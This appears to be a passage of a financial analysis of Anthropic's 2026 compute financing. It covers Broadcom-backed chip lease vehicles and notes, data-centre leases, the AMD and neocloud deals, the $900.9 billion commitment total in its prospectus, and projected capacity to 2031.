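- First vehicle: about $35 billion for slightly more than 1 GW

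The two prices are so close that the $125.2 billion probably covers all or nearly all of the 3.5 GW agreed in April.

The larger figure, $161.2 billion, is most likely the same rent with interest included. If Anthropic paid in equal quarterly instalments over five years, the $36 billion difference would imply an interest rate of about 10%. That seems high, since interest at the first vehicle's average of 6% would add only about $21 billion. The rent may include a profit for the equipment's owners, or the larger total may cover something besides interest, such as later orders. If the two figures do describe the same rent, $125.2 billion better measures how much equipment Anthropic is getting, and $161.2 billion how much cash it will have to pay. They overlap almost completely, so adding them would count the same leases twice.

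The vehicles may not have financed all of this $125.2 billion of equipment. The October vehicle would pay for about half. The June vehicle's chips probably come from an earlier order, because its racks had begun to arrive by August 2026 and the April agreement covers capacity from 2027. In that case, about $62 billion of chips still need financing. If the June chips are part of the same order, the gap is about $27 billion.

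### Broadcom's notes

Broadcom has also agreed to lend to Anthropic directly. Under an agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026, Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of its chip rent with notes, or promises to pay later. This would cover about a third of the $125.2 billion. Rijo found in the filed text that the notes can only be used to pay rent, so Anthropic never receives any cash.

The notes carry 9% interest, more than the 8.5% that even the junior lenders in the first vehicle charge. The rate is 13% if Anthropic issues the notes during what the contract calls a breach period. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it. If Anthropic used a note to pay $1 billion of rent and left the note outstanding for five years, it would owe $1.56 billion at 9%, or $1.9 billion at 13%.

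Broadcom could also convert the notes into Anthropic shares or bring in another company to provide the financing, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Anthropic expected not to issue any notes before its listing. With $131 billion on hand, it has little reason to borrow at 9%, so the notes are probably a reserve for a period when rent rises faster than sales.

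The notes may be less useful in a crisis. Anthropic warned investors that some defaults could make a large part of its lease payments due immediately while also limiting its ability to use the notes to make those payments. Anthropic has put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

Broadcom is therefore Anthropic's supplier, its lender and the guarantor of its vehicles' senior debt. Anthropic told investors that these roles create potential conflicts of interest that could affect its access to computing power. For example, if Anthropic moved some of its work to AMD's chips, it would buy less from the company whose guarantee keeps its rent down. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Nvidia was already using its balance sheet in this way and that Broadcom had to follow.

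### The $50 billion plan and the Fluidstack sites

Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, but outside lenders have provided most of the money. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan: the $34.5 billion for TPUs and $15.2 billion for five data centres that Fluidstack will lease.

| Site | Developer | IT load | Debt | Debt per MW |
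| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.3 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |
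| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.2 billion | $10.6 million |

The differences in the last column may reflect how much of their own money developers put in, rather than how much the buildings cost. On average, the debt per megawatt is less than a third of the roughly $35 million that the TPUs cost.

Lake Mariner's lenders charge 7.75% interest, two percentage points more than the A2 lenders, even though Google guarantees part of the rent. Epoch AI suggests the higher rate reflects worries about construction delays and the limits of Google's support. TeraWulf has promised to pay to complete the buildings, but Google's guarantee takes effect only when the lease begins, so it does not protect lenders if a building is never finished. Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in return for its support. Fluidstack can extend its ten-year lease at Lake Mariner twice, by five years each time.

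### Kentucky and Theseus

Anthropic later began to lease buildings itself. In mid-June, the press reported that it had signed more than a dozen preliminary American leases totalling over 1 GW, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Signs 12+ Preliminary U.S. Data‑Center Leases Totaling Over 1 GW*. Anthropic was also discussing guarantees from Google, which had made no public commitment.

On 6 July, TeraWulf announced a firm lease under which its subsidiary Raylan Data will provide Anthropic with about 401 MW at Hawesville, Kentucky, for 20 years, with delivery between late 2027 and early 2028. Cape Fear Advisors found the terms in TeraWulf's SEC filing. Anthropic itself is the tenant, which is the main difference from Lake Mariner, also developed by TeraWulf. Anthropic avoids paying a middleman's margin on the rent, but it has to fill the building itself. Unless Google or another company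 guarantees the rent, TeraWulf's lenders will have to rely on Anthropic's own promise to pay for 20 years.

In August, Anthropic helped to set up a new developer called Theseus Infrastructure. Macquarie (2026) announced that its asset management business and GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, would own the company. Theseus is to develop data centres, run them and lease them to Anthropic under long-term agreements, starting in the United States. Its owners will provide most of the equity for each project, and Anthropic or others could provide the rest.

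Theseus lets Anthropic influence the choice of sites and the design of the buildings before construction starts. With TeraWulf and the other former cryptocurrency miners, Anthropic has to take sites they already control. Theseus will be slower, because it still has to find sites. The partners gave no locations, megawatts or prices, so the announcement adds nothing definite to Anthropic's capacity yet.

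### AMD

Anthropic and AMD announced a partnership in July 2026 for up to 2 GW of MI450 GPUs, delivered in AMD's Helios racks. They planned to start installing the first gigawatt in the first half of 2027. AMD also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic at a later date, according to W.Media's *Anthropic strikes US$ 45 billion AI compute deal with Nscale* (2026).

Both figures are maximums, so Anthropic has not necessarily committed to the full 2 GW. W.Media does not mention a minimum purchase or any conditions on AMD's investment. In similar deals, Amazon's remaining investment depends on milestones for computing capacity, and Akamai's warrant grows as Anthropic spends more, so AMD may well release its money as Anthropic installs more AMD GPUs.

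If AMD's systems cost as much per gigawatt as the TPUs, 2 GW would cost about $70 billion, and AMD's $5 billion investment would equal about 7% of that. AMD has good reason to offer an incentive because it sells far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and other customers may be more willing to try Helios racks if Claude runs well on them. Anthropic gains another supplier to bargain with, and might use AMD's chips in the buildings it has leased. Global Data Center Hub points out that a building leased today can take whichever chips arrive when it is finished, although different racks need different cooling and power equipment.

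### Small capital spending, large leases

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, enough to buy about 14 MW of chips at the price of the TPUs in the first vehicle. At the end of June, it had about $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet started, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier.

The capital spending figure is what a company paid to buy assets over six months, while the lease figure is rent that Anthropic will owe over many years, under leases due to start between 2026 and 2028. The leased chips and buildings belong to vehicles and developers, so the cost of buying them appears in other companies' accounts.

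The leases are not on Anthropic's balance sheet either, because American accounting rules put a lease on the tenant's balance sheet only when the owner makes the asset available. If Anthropic signed a five-year lease in June 2026 for racks due in March 2027, at $2 billion a year, the $10 billion of rent would appear only in the notes to its accounts until March. When the racks arrived, Anthropic would record a debt of about $8.4 billion, which is the future rent minus interest at 6%, and an asset of similar size for the right to use the machines. The lease would still add nothing to its capital spending.

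Anthropic's balance sheet will therefore grow very quickly between 2026 and 2028, even if Anthropic signs no new deals. The company's recorded debts at the end of June left out most of what it had promised to pay. The TPU leases probably make up a large part of the $321.4 billion, and could be half of it if the $161.2 billion figure includes interest, as figures in such lease disclosures normally do.

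Some of the leases could still be cancelled or never begin. According to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's total obligations in November could be terminated or depended on conditions being met before they began. That figure includes contracts other than leases, so it can't simply be subtracted from the $321.4 billion.

Anthropic almost certainly took on most of its $417 billion of computing commitments in 2026, when its sales were growing fastest. According to Global Data Center Hub's reading of the prospectus, on 31 December 2025 it had only $54.6 billion of minimum purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started. Forlini's statement that Anthropic signed the $417 billion of deals on that date is therefore almost certainly wrong.

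### Twenty-year buildings and five-year chips

The Kentucky building and some of Anthropic's power contracts will outlast several sets of chips. Some power and data centre agreements run for 20 years, with rent that rises each year. They include take-or-pay payments and require Anthropic to pay for fuel with no upper limit. Some of the planned sites will generate their own power from natural gas. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a power contract held by an American data centre company, and has promised to cover any rise in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause.

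The unlimited fuel clause is a fairly small risk for Anthropic. The American market prices gas per million BTU, and a 400 MW gas plant running all year would burn about 28 million of those units. If the price rose by $1 per unit, Anthropic would pay about $28 million more a year, compared with more than $3 billion a year in rent for 400 MW of TPUs.

The length of the lease is the larger risk. At 22V Research's price of $2 million per MW, the Kentucky building would cost about $800 million a year, or $16 billion over 20 years before any yearly increases. If Anthropic no longer wanted the building when the first chip leases ended, it would still owe about $12 billion. It could try to find another tenant, and a building with a large power supply is valuable today. But Anthropic would most likely want to leave when the whole industry had too much capacity, which would make a tenant harder to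 find.

Global Data Center Hub argues that lenders who finance long power contracts face more risk than those who finance chips, because chip lenders can sell the racks, while a gas plant built for one customer depends on that customer paying for 20 years. This seems half right, since a gas plant at a remote site is hard to reuse but keeps working for decades, while a five-year-old accelerator may be worth very little. Chip lenders are safer mainly because they get their money back sooner and Broadcom guarantees most of it.

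The mismatch also has an advantage for Anthropic. In the early 2030s it will be able to replace its chips with much better ones without looking for a new site. If power connections are still scarce then, a lease at a price agreed in 2026 could be worth a lot. A company that expects to need far more computing in ten years should want long leases on buildings and short leases on chips, which is roughly what Anthropic has. This would hurt Anthropic only if its need for computing shrank.

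### Will lenders fund it?

All of this depends on lenders continuing to finance chips and buildings. Epoch AI studied this financing in August 2026, using Anthropic as a test case. It collected public disclosures about the $50 billion plan, identified the debt behind the chips and the five Fluidstack sites, and worked out who would repay each loan if Anthropic or Fluidstack could not. It also compared interest rates on debt with and without a guarantee. It concluded that financing is unlikely to limit the growth of AI computing in the near term, at least if established suppliers are willing to carry part of the risk.

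The study's best evidence is that lenders provided nearly $50 billion for a plan that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. The lenders included investors who bought $4.5 billion of junior debt that Broadcom did not guarantee.

That $4.5 billion is only 9% of the debt in the study, though. Broadcom or Google backed the rest to some degree, so the study is better evidence of lenders' trust in those two companies than in Anthropic. The projects in the study had also already found lenders. Nscale still needs at least $30 billion for Anthropic's campus in West Virginia, so it would have been a less encouraging example.

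The timing further weakens the argument that lenders were willing to bet on Anthropic's future growth. Epoch AI wrote that much of the financing came together in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped, but the TPU financing, which is more than two-thirds of the total, did not close until June. Annualised revenue had passed $30 billion by early April and $47 billion by May, so the lenders who committed $34.5 billion could already see most of the growth. The building loans are better evidence of lending ahead of revenue, but they had Google's support.

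Events since August have mostly supported Epoch AI's conclusion. The $63 billion vehicle is larger than everything in the study combined, and the banks announced it in a month when investors were selling neocloud stocks over worries about debt. A larger share of it is also unguaranteed, which partly counters the objection that lenders trust only Broadcom.

Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone described the first vehicle as the start of a platform for more than 20 GW of chips by 2028, for Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. At $35 billion per GW, 20 GW would cost about $700 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share as in the October deal, its guarantees would cover up to about $480 billion of debt, more than four times the AI revenue it expects in its 2027 financial year. Moody's was already cautious about a small fraction of that amount. Reaching 20 GW would require lenders to accept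 a much smaller guarantee, or Google and other companies to share the risk with Broadcom.

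## What the commitments add up to and when they fall due

Anthropic's prospectus includes cloud minimums, chip leases, building leases and power contracts in a single total. The most widely quoted version, $900.9 billion, comes from *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed on 10 November. EconoTimes reported that $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The table includes the first year's payments in the $451.6 billion.

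| Period | Due | Length | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | 1 year | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | 3.25 years | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | 15 years | $30 billion |
| Whole period | $900.9 billion | 19.25 years | $47 billion |

Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $39 billion a year at that rate. Its commitments are nearly twice that amount in the first year and average about three times that amount a year over the following three years. The increase comes mainly from leases and cloud contracts for machines due in 2027 and 2028.

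The average for 2031 to 2045 is misleading, because payments will be much higher at the start of that period than at the end. The Google and Microsoft minimums end in 2033, and five-year leases on chips that arrive in 2027 and 2028 end in 2032 and 2033. By the late 2030s Anthropic will mostly owe rent on buildings and payments for power. If three quarters of the $449.3 billion fell due by the end of 2034, Anthropic would owe about $84 billion a year from 2031 to 2034 and about $10 billion a year afterwards. That fall would only reflect existing contracts ending, and Anthropic will presumably sign others if it is still growing.

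Anthropic will owe the $900.9 billion over nearly two decades and will receive computing services, chips or buildings in return for most of the payments, so the total is not a debt in the ordinary sense. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) rightly distinguishes the commitments from money already spent or already due. A payment due in 2040 burdens Anthropic less than the same payment due next year. At an interest rate of 6%, about the average on the first Broadcom vehicle, the whole schedule is worth roughly $630 billion to $680 billion today, depending on how early the later payments fall.

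### Why the published totals differ

At least seven totals have circulated since September. They differ because Anthropic kept signing contracts and journalists had to choose which ones to add up while Anthropic left its own total blank. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report of 29 September, drew on a confidential draft of the prospectus. The later totals came from the public versions.

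| Total | Who gave it, in 2026 | What it appears to count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $517 billion or $518 billion | The Information and Reuters, September | Six partners in the draft prospectus |
| At least $475 billion | Kahn, 26 October | Cloud purchases, without leased chips |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini, October | $417 billion of signed deals, plus an estimate for later TPUs |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn, 26 October | The $475 billion, leased chips and the estimate for later TPUs |
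| Roughly $800 billion | Mowshowitz, 28 October | A rounded total from the public filing |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, 10 November | The same, with newer contracts |

Reuters listed the parts of its figure, and they add up:

- Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums: $111.1 billion + $110 billion + $31.4 billion = $252.5 billion
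- Broadcom leases: $161.2 billion
- SpaceX, which Reuters called xAI after its AI business: up to $84.5 billion
- AMD: more than $20 billion
- Total: about $518 billion

The Information's $517 billion is so close to Reuters' $518 billion that it very likely counts the same contracts. Reuters wrote that Anthropic expected to spend "at least" that much, but the total included the maximum for SpaceX, which Anthropic could avoid by giving notice. Without SpaceX, the figure is about $434 billion. The total was also out of date within weeks, because by early November the Google, Microsoft and SpaceX amounts had grown by about $60 billion combined.

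Kahn's $475 billion total also includes money that Anthropic might not have to pay. It counts $389.9 billion for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, which matches the October filing's minimums for the first three companies plus the full $120.5 billion that Anthropic might pay SpaceX. Nscale and Lambda account for about $80 billion of the other $85 billion. Without the SpaceX payments, the minimum is nearer $355 billion, and part of that depends on Nscale and Lambda finding financing and a building.

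To reach $750 billion, Kahn included deals to lease chips. The TPU leases come to $125.2 billion without interest, which is less than half of the $275 billion he added. The rest is almost certainly the top of Anthropic's estimate for TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031:

- $475 billion + $125.2 billion + $150 billion = $750.2 billion

Forlini's range includes the same estimate, since $417 billion plus $125 billion to $150 billion gives $542 billion to $567 billion. What the $417 billion covers is less clear. The three cloud minimums and the TPU leases come to $394.6 billion, and the AMD deal could supply most of the remaining $22 billion. If so, most of the gap between the two Fortune articles comes from SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda, which Kahn counted and Forlini left out.

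Both articles therefore included up to $150 billion that Anthropic leaves out of its own total. Radar Digital puts all such payments, which fall under agreements with no fixed value, at $150 billion to $175 billion. Google's part is $125 billion to $150 billion, so about $25 billion relates to something else. Adding all these payments to the November figure would give roughly $1.05 trillion to $1.08 trillion. That total would be a reasonable forecast of what Anthropic might pay under its existing agreements, but would mix fixed obligations with estimates that could change by tens of billions.

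Mowshowitz did not break down his figure. He may have added the $321.4 billion of leases that had not started by June to Kahn's $475 billion of purchases, which gives $796 billion. His figure was the closest to the total that Anthropic published five days later.

The signing dates confirm that Forlini was wrong to date all $417 billion of deals to 31 December 2025. According to Sean, Anthropic signed with Microsoft in November 2025, Google in March 2026 and Amazon in April 2026. The Google and Amazon minimums alone made up $224.5 billion in the October filing. Anthropic's financial year ends on 31 December, so Forlini probably mistook the date of the accounts for the date of the contracts.

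Anthropic's total covers commitments and leases signed "as of and after September 30, 2026", according to the definition Rijo quoted, so it includes October's deals even though the payment schedule starts from 30 September. The total rose by $5.5 billion in the eight days between the two November amendments, and about three quarters of the increase falls due before 2031. These changes are small relative to the total, but they explain why two accurate articles from the same fortnight can give different totals.

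### What makes up the $900.9 billion

Public figures for individual contracts account for most of the total:

- Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums: $276.2 billion
- TPU leases, probably including interest: $161.2 billion
- Nscale and Lambda: about $80 billion
- Akamai, Volta and CoreWeave: about $30 billion, partly from press estimates
- AMD: at least $20 billion
- SpaceX: up to $120.5 billion, if Anthropic counts the full term

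These come to about $570 billion without SpaceX and $690 billion with it, leaving between $210 billion and $330 billion. Most of the remainder is probably data centre rent and power payments, because the known cloud contracts and chip leases end well before 2045. It may also include chip leases that Anthropic signed after the September draft.

The remainder is less surprising given the size of Anthropic's leases. At the end of June, Anthropic had $321.4 billion of leases that had not started, about twice the $165 billion that Sean cites for Amazon, a much larger company that also builds many of its own data centres.

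At its maximum of $44.6 billion, Nscale's contract is 5.0% of the $900.9 billion total. At full size, it would bring Nscale about $7.4 billion a year, or about 6% of the average yearly payments between late 2027 and 2030. The deal is one of Anthropic's largest with a neocloud, but Anthropic has promised more than twice as much to Amazon and nearly three times as much to Google.

### Firm and conditional commitments

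About a quarter of the total may never become payable. In the amendment of 2 November, Anthropic wrote that $213.8 billion relates to arrangements that can still be terminated or that begin only if certain conditions are met. Examples of these conditions include the other party's ability to secure "financing, facilities, or regulatory approvals", as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion was due by September 2027.

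| | Firm | Conditional | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $65.5 billion | $4.3 billion | $69.8 billion |
| After September 2027 | $616.1 billion | $209.5 billion | $825.6 billion |
| Total on 2 November | $681.6 billion | $213.8 billion | $895.4 billion |

Anthropic has very little room to reduce its payments in the first year. Even if every conditional contract fell through, it would still owe 94% of the money due by September 2027. The conditional contracts matter more from late 2027, when they make up about a quarter of the remaining commitments.

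Nscale and Lambda are the clearest examples of conditional commitments. Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so it must try hard but would not necessarily be in breach if lenders refused. If Anthropic counts Nscale's contract at full value, that contract makes up about a fifth of the conditional total, and Nscale and Lambda together make up 37%. The AMD deal also has conditions, including terms on pricing and financing. That still leaves more than $100 billion of conditional commitments not clearly tied to a known deal. Building leases and power contracts are likely candidates, since they often depend on permits and a grid connection.

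The $213.8 billion doesn't seem to include the SpaceX agreements, although either company can end them in 2027. If Anthropic counted the months after the first possible exit as conditional, its conditional payments to SpaceX between June and September 2027 would be at least $12.4 billion, about three times the $4.3 billion it disclosed for all suppliers combined. Anthropic probably leaves those months out of the total, because companies normally disclose only the part of a purchase contract that they can't cancel. If it instead treats them as firm, the table overstates its firm obligations by around $90 billion.

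Reuters found that about 80% of the $518 billion was firm, but SpaceX made up most of the cancellable part. That share is therefore not comparable with the 76% in the November amendment.

Anthropic can leave its conditional contracts with Nscale and Lambda if the supplier fails, but not because it has ordered too much capacity. Each contract becomes firm once the supplier has closed its loans, found its site and obtained its approvals, and Anthropic may then have to pay for capacity it no longer needs.

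Anthropic does have some protection if demand for Claude falls sharply. Many suppliers borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay, so lenders would probably hesitate to fund them, and contracts still without financing would then fail at about the time Anthropic wanted fewer machines. A slump in 2029 would come too late for this to affect most contracts, because their financing would already be in place.

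Firm commitments bind Anthropic but don't guarantee that the supplier will deliver. Part of the TPU order probably still needs lenders, and Anthropic's promise to pay rent is of little use if nobody buys the chips.

### Suppliers that need to borrow

Anthropic's November warning about late or repriced capacity applies to suppliers that depend on "third-party financing or credit support". Credit support includes guarantees such as Broadcom's and Google's. A supplier could run into trouble even while banks are still lending if a guarantor decides it has taken on enough risk.

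Higher borrowing costs would cause problems well before lenders stopped lending. In the earlier example, Nscale borrowed $30 billion at 8% and had about $6 billion left for running costs and profit. At 10%, it would pay $2.1 billion more in interest and have about $4 billion left. At 12%, it would have $2 billion left, which would probably not cover its running costs. Nscale would then have to ask Anthropic for a higher price, build less or abandon the project.

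Tighter credit could delay several projects in the same year, because Nscale, Lambda and Volta all need lenders willing to risk money on AI data centres.

The evidence on credit in autumn 2026 is mixed. The fall in neocloud shares, Nscale's delayed listing and Elon Musk's October post about lenders pulling back all point to tighter credit, but none is very direct evidence. Share prices are a poor guide to what lenders charge, and Nscale's delay had a lot to do with its valuation.

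Cape Fear Advisors compared Musk's post with the $63 billion financing vehicle for Anthropic's TPUs, which Broadcom and its partners announced the next day. Lenders were clearly still funding some AI data centres, though Broadcom's guarantee makes the deal weak evidence that Nscale or Lambda could borrow on good terms. Most likely, lenders had become choosier. They would still finance a project with a strong guarantor or a finished site, but would turn down a young company with neither, or charge it more.

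Large technology companies were also competing for the same investors. On 27 October, Radar Digital reported that Meta was seeking up to $95 billion in a share sale to pay for AI. An investor who can buy shares in Meta, which makes large profits from advertising, has less reason to take a risk on a company that has never built a large data centre.

Anthropic's own credit will matter more as it relies less on guarantors. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Cape Fear Advisors argued that companies building for Anthropic look to its credit rating rather than its share price. This is right for any developer that will repay its lenders from the rent Anthropic pays. A higher share price does little for such a developer directly, whereas a better rating could lower the developer's interest rate and decide whether a project goes ahead.

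SpaceX might gain if credit became scarce. It borrows on its own account, so its capacity doesn't depend on lenders approving each contract, and most of its machines for Anthropic are already running. Cape Fear Advisors points out that a credit squeeze could lead Anthropic to keep SpaceX as a supplier rather than drop it first. Anthropic would then continue paying SpaceX's higher prices while it waited for suppliers that could not yet pay for their chips.

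## How much capacity arrives, and what spreading suppliers achieves

The Information counted at least 14.8 GW of capacity that Anthropic had agreed to rent or lease since October 2025. Public figures for the individual deals come close to that total:

- Amazon: up to 5,000 MW
- Google and Broadcom, April 2026: about 3,500 MW
- AMD: up to 2,000 MW
- Google, October 2025: over 1,000 MW
- Microsoft: up to 1,000 MW
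- SpaceX, Nscale, Lambda, Volta and the Kentucky lease: about 2,100 MW together

The Amazon, AMD and Microsoft agreements account for 8,000 MW, more than half of the total, but they give only maximums. Nscale's 460 MW is about 3% of the total and is due from late 2027.

### What Anthropic runs today

Anthropic does not publish its capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that it was using about 1,377 MW of IT load at the end of 2025, with a likely range of 992 MW to 1,889 MW. The estimate relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. OpenAI wrote the memo to argue that it led in computing, according to Quartz (2026), so it had a reason to guess low. Epoch AI also counted about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Those chips alone would draw about 600 MW, so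 the memo's figure is at least plausible.

The suppliers' figures allow a rough estimate for December 2026:

- **Amazon, about 1,600 MW.** New Carlisle was running at about 1,037 MW in November, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A Mississippi site that Anthropic probably uses would bring that to about 1,300 MW. The total could be as high as 1,900 MW, because Anthropic was already using over a million Trainium2 chips in April and expected nearly 1 GW of further capacity by the end of the year.
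- **Google's TPUs, about 1,000 MW.** This includes the racks that the first Broadcom vehicle has already delivered.
- **SpaceX, about 800 MW.** At June's price, the full monthly fee would pay for 1,100 MW. But SpaceX's two Colossus sites have only about 1,250 MW between them, and it also trains Grok there.
- **CoreWeave and others, perhaps 100 MW.**

That makes about 3,500 MW, a total that can be checked against Anthropic's bills. Its $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter would have paid for about 590 MW at SpaceX's price, and the other $4.9 billion for nearly 2,000 MW at $10 million per MW a year. Anthropic would have averaged about 2,500 MW that quarter, while SpaceX and Amazon were still adding machines.

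OpenAI predicted 3 GW to 4 GW for the end of 2026 in its memo, according to taekim in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Parekh cites a projection of 5 GW for the same date by Measured AI, a newsletter about AI construction. The forecasts may differ mainly because the first counts IT load and the second counts all the electricity the sites draw. A site in Louisiana that will house chips for Anthropic draws 330 MW to deliver 245 MW of IT load. At that ratio, the midpoint of OpenAI's range, 3,500 MW, would need about 4,700 MW of electricity.

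### A timetable to 2031

Capacity is firmly due, for the purposes of the table below, if Anthropic has a binding commitment and the supplier has the money to provide it. About 2,600 MW passes that test for 2027:

- The rest of the first Broadcom vehicle's TPUs: 700 MW
- Half of the TPUs that the $63 billion vehicle can buy: 900 MW
- Google Cloud: 500 MW, if the minimum spend pays for capacity at $10 million per MW a year
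- Microsoft: 400 MW, if the minimum spend pays for capacity at Nscale's price
- Volta: about 100 MW

Volta is the least certain of these. Park (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s $965B IPO Path Runs Through Seven Compute Corridors Across Three Continents* that JPMorgan had backed the arrangement with a $1.3 billion letter of credit, which would cover more than four years of Volta's rent.

| End of year | Running in December 2026 and still under firm contract | Firmly due after that | Merely possible |
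| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 3,500 MW | | |
| 2027 | 2,700 MW | 2,600 MW | 3,400 MW |
| 2028 | 2,700 MW | 3,500 MW | 8,700 MW |
| 2029 | 2,700 MW | 3,500 MW | 9,600 MW |
| 2030 | 2,700 MW | 3,500 MW | 11,300 MW |
| 2031 | 2,400 MW | 3,500 MW | 12,000 MW |

SpaceX's 800 MW moves to the last column in 2027, when either company can end the agreements, and drops out of the table in 2029. The first TPU leases start to expire in 2031.

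The last column involves the most guesswork. It includes the 4,000 MW that Amazon could still add, spread evenly over 2027 to 2030 because Amazon has given no schedule. AMD's first gigawatt could start arriving in the first half of 2027, according to W.Media. The table puts the second in 2028, along with Nscale, Lambda and the half of the 2027 TPU order that still seems to need lenders. The TPUs that Anthropic expects to buy for 2028 to 2031 add about 2,800 MW, if $125 billion to $150 billion pays for five years at $10 million per MW a year.

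Nscale's 460 MW appears in the 2028 row, although its first machines could arrive in late 2027 under the original schedule. By then, Anthropic should have more than ten times 460 MW from other suppliers. If Nscale failed, Anthropic would lose a useful amount of capacity but could still carry out its plans.

Measured AI projects 9.5 GW for 2027 and over 15 GW for 2028. The table reaches 15 GW in 2028 only if every possible megawatt arrives on time. Peterson (2026), in *Anthropic*, a note for 22V Research, expects more than 30 GW by the end of the decade. He understood from Broadcom's September earnings call that Anthropic would want 5 GW of Broadcom's chips in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028. Those figures describe demand and are well above the TPU capacity in Anthropic's announced contracts.

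Broadcom's Hock Tan was more cautious. He said on that call, "We can ship significantly more," but wondered whether customers would deploy the chips on time (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). Anthropic has good reason to share that worry. Its leased TPUs will need about 4,500 MW, while the five Fluidstack sites and the Kentucky building together have room for about 1,830 MW of chips. (The table omits these buildings because it already includes the chips that will fill them.) That space is roughly enough for the TPUs firmly due in 2027, but Anthropic needs another 2,700 MW of buildings for the rest. It has been discussing up to 1 GW with one developer, Stream Data Centers, according to Parekh, and it may have signed leases that haven't been announced.

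### What a megawatt costs from each supplier

The Nscale calculation, which divides a deal's value by its years and megawatts, also works for several other suppliers, though the results do not all measure the same thing.

| Supplier | Millions of dollars per MW a year | Chips | What the price covers | Length | How firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX | About 34 | Older Nvidia GPUs | Full service | Into 2029 | Either side can leave in 2027 |
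| Lambda | About 17, if the term is six years | Nvidia | Full service | Undisclosed | Depends on a building lease |
| Nscale | About 16 | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Full service | Six years | Depends on financing |
| Volta | 12.5 to 13.8 | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Full service, perhaps without electricity | Six years | Undisclosed |
| Broadcom leases | About 9, or 7 without interest | TPUs | Chips only | Five years | Firm once delivered |
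| Microsoft | At least 6.7 | Nvidia | Full service | Nearly seven years | Firm minimum |
| Amazon | At least 2.2 | Trainium | Full service | Ten years | Firm minimum |

Lambda's figure uses the 350 MW given in Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Reportedly Signs $35 Billion Lambda Cloud Deal*. Peterson puts both Nscale and Lambda at about $16 million per megawatt per year, which would make Lambda's term a little over six years. Akamai, CoreWeave and AMD have not published enough to calculate a figure.

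The Microsoft figure, like the Amazon one, divides a minimum spend by a maximum capacity, so the true price is higher.

The Broadcom figure leaves out the building and the electricity. Adding them would bring it to about $12 million, slightly more than the earlier estimate from the first vehicle's terms. Two outside estimates suggest the price for chips is about right. Christian Okoye of the research firm Occam Edge, cited by Parekh, estimated that chips for the Louisiana site would cost roughly $200 million a month, or $9.8 million per MW a year. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute* (2025) estimates Google's October 2025 contract at about $12 billion a year for 1.2 GW, or $10 million per MW, though that was for a full cloud service and counted all the site's electricity.

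TPUs and Trainium avoid Nvidia's profit margin, but estimates of the saving vary. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute* puts it at no more than about 25%. Epoch AI cites an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that a recent TPU costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a comparable Nvidia GPU. Google can keep part of that saving when it sets its prices, so the smaller figure is probably closer to what Anthropic saves.

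Newer chips can do more computing with the same electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a megawatt can power 688 H100s, an Nvidia GPU from 2022, or enough of Nvidia's later GB200s to match about 1,210 H100s, measured by how many 8-bit calculations each chip can do. SpaceX's sites contain both. Even if every GPU were a GB200, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $28,000 a year for one H100's worth of computing, compared with about $12,000 for leased TPUs in a powered building. The price per megawatt alone is therefore a poor guide to the price of a token.

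The length of the contract matters because the supplier has to recover the cost of the chips before the customer leaves. If the chips cost $35 million per MW, the supplier has to earn $5.8 million per MW a year to recover that over six years, but $17.5 million a year to recover it over two. SpaceX could not count on Anthropic staying even one year, which would help to explain a high price even without a shortage.

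### Running Claude on four kinds of chip

Anthropic can use all these suppliers only because Claude runs on Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs. The numbers that make up a trained model can move from one kind of chip to another fairly easily, but engineers have to rewrite the code for the most heavily used operations, because each kind has its own programming tools and arranges its memory differently.

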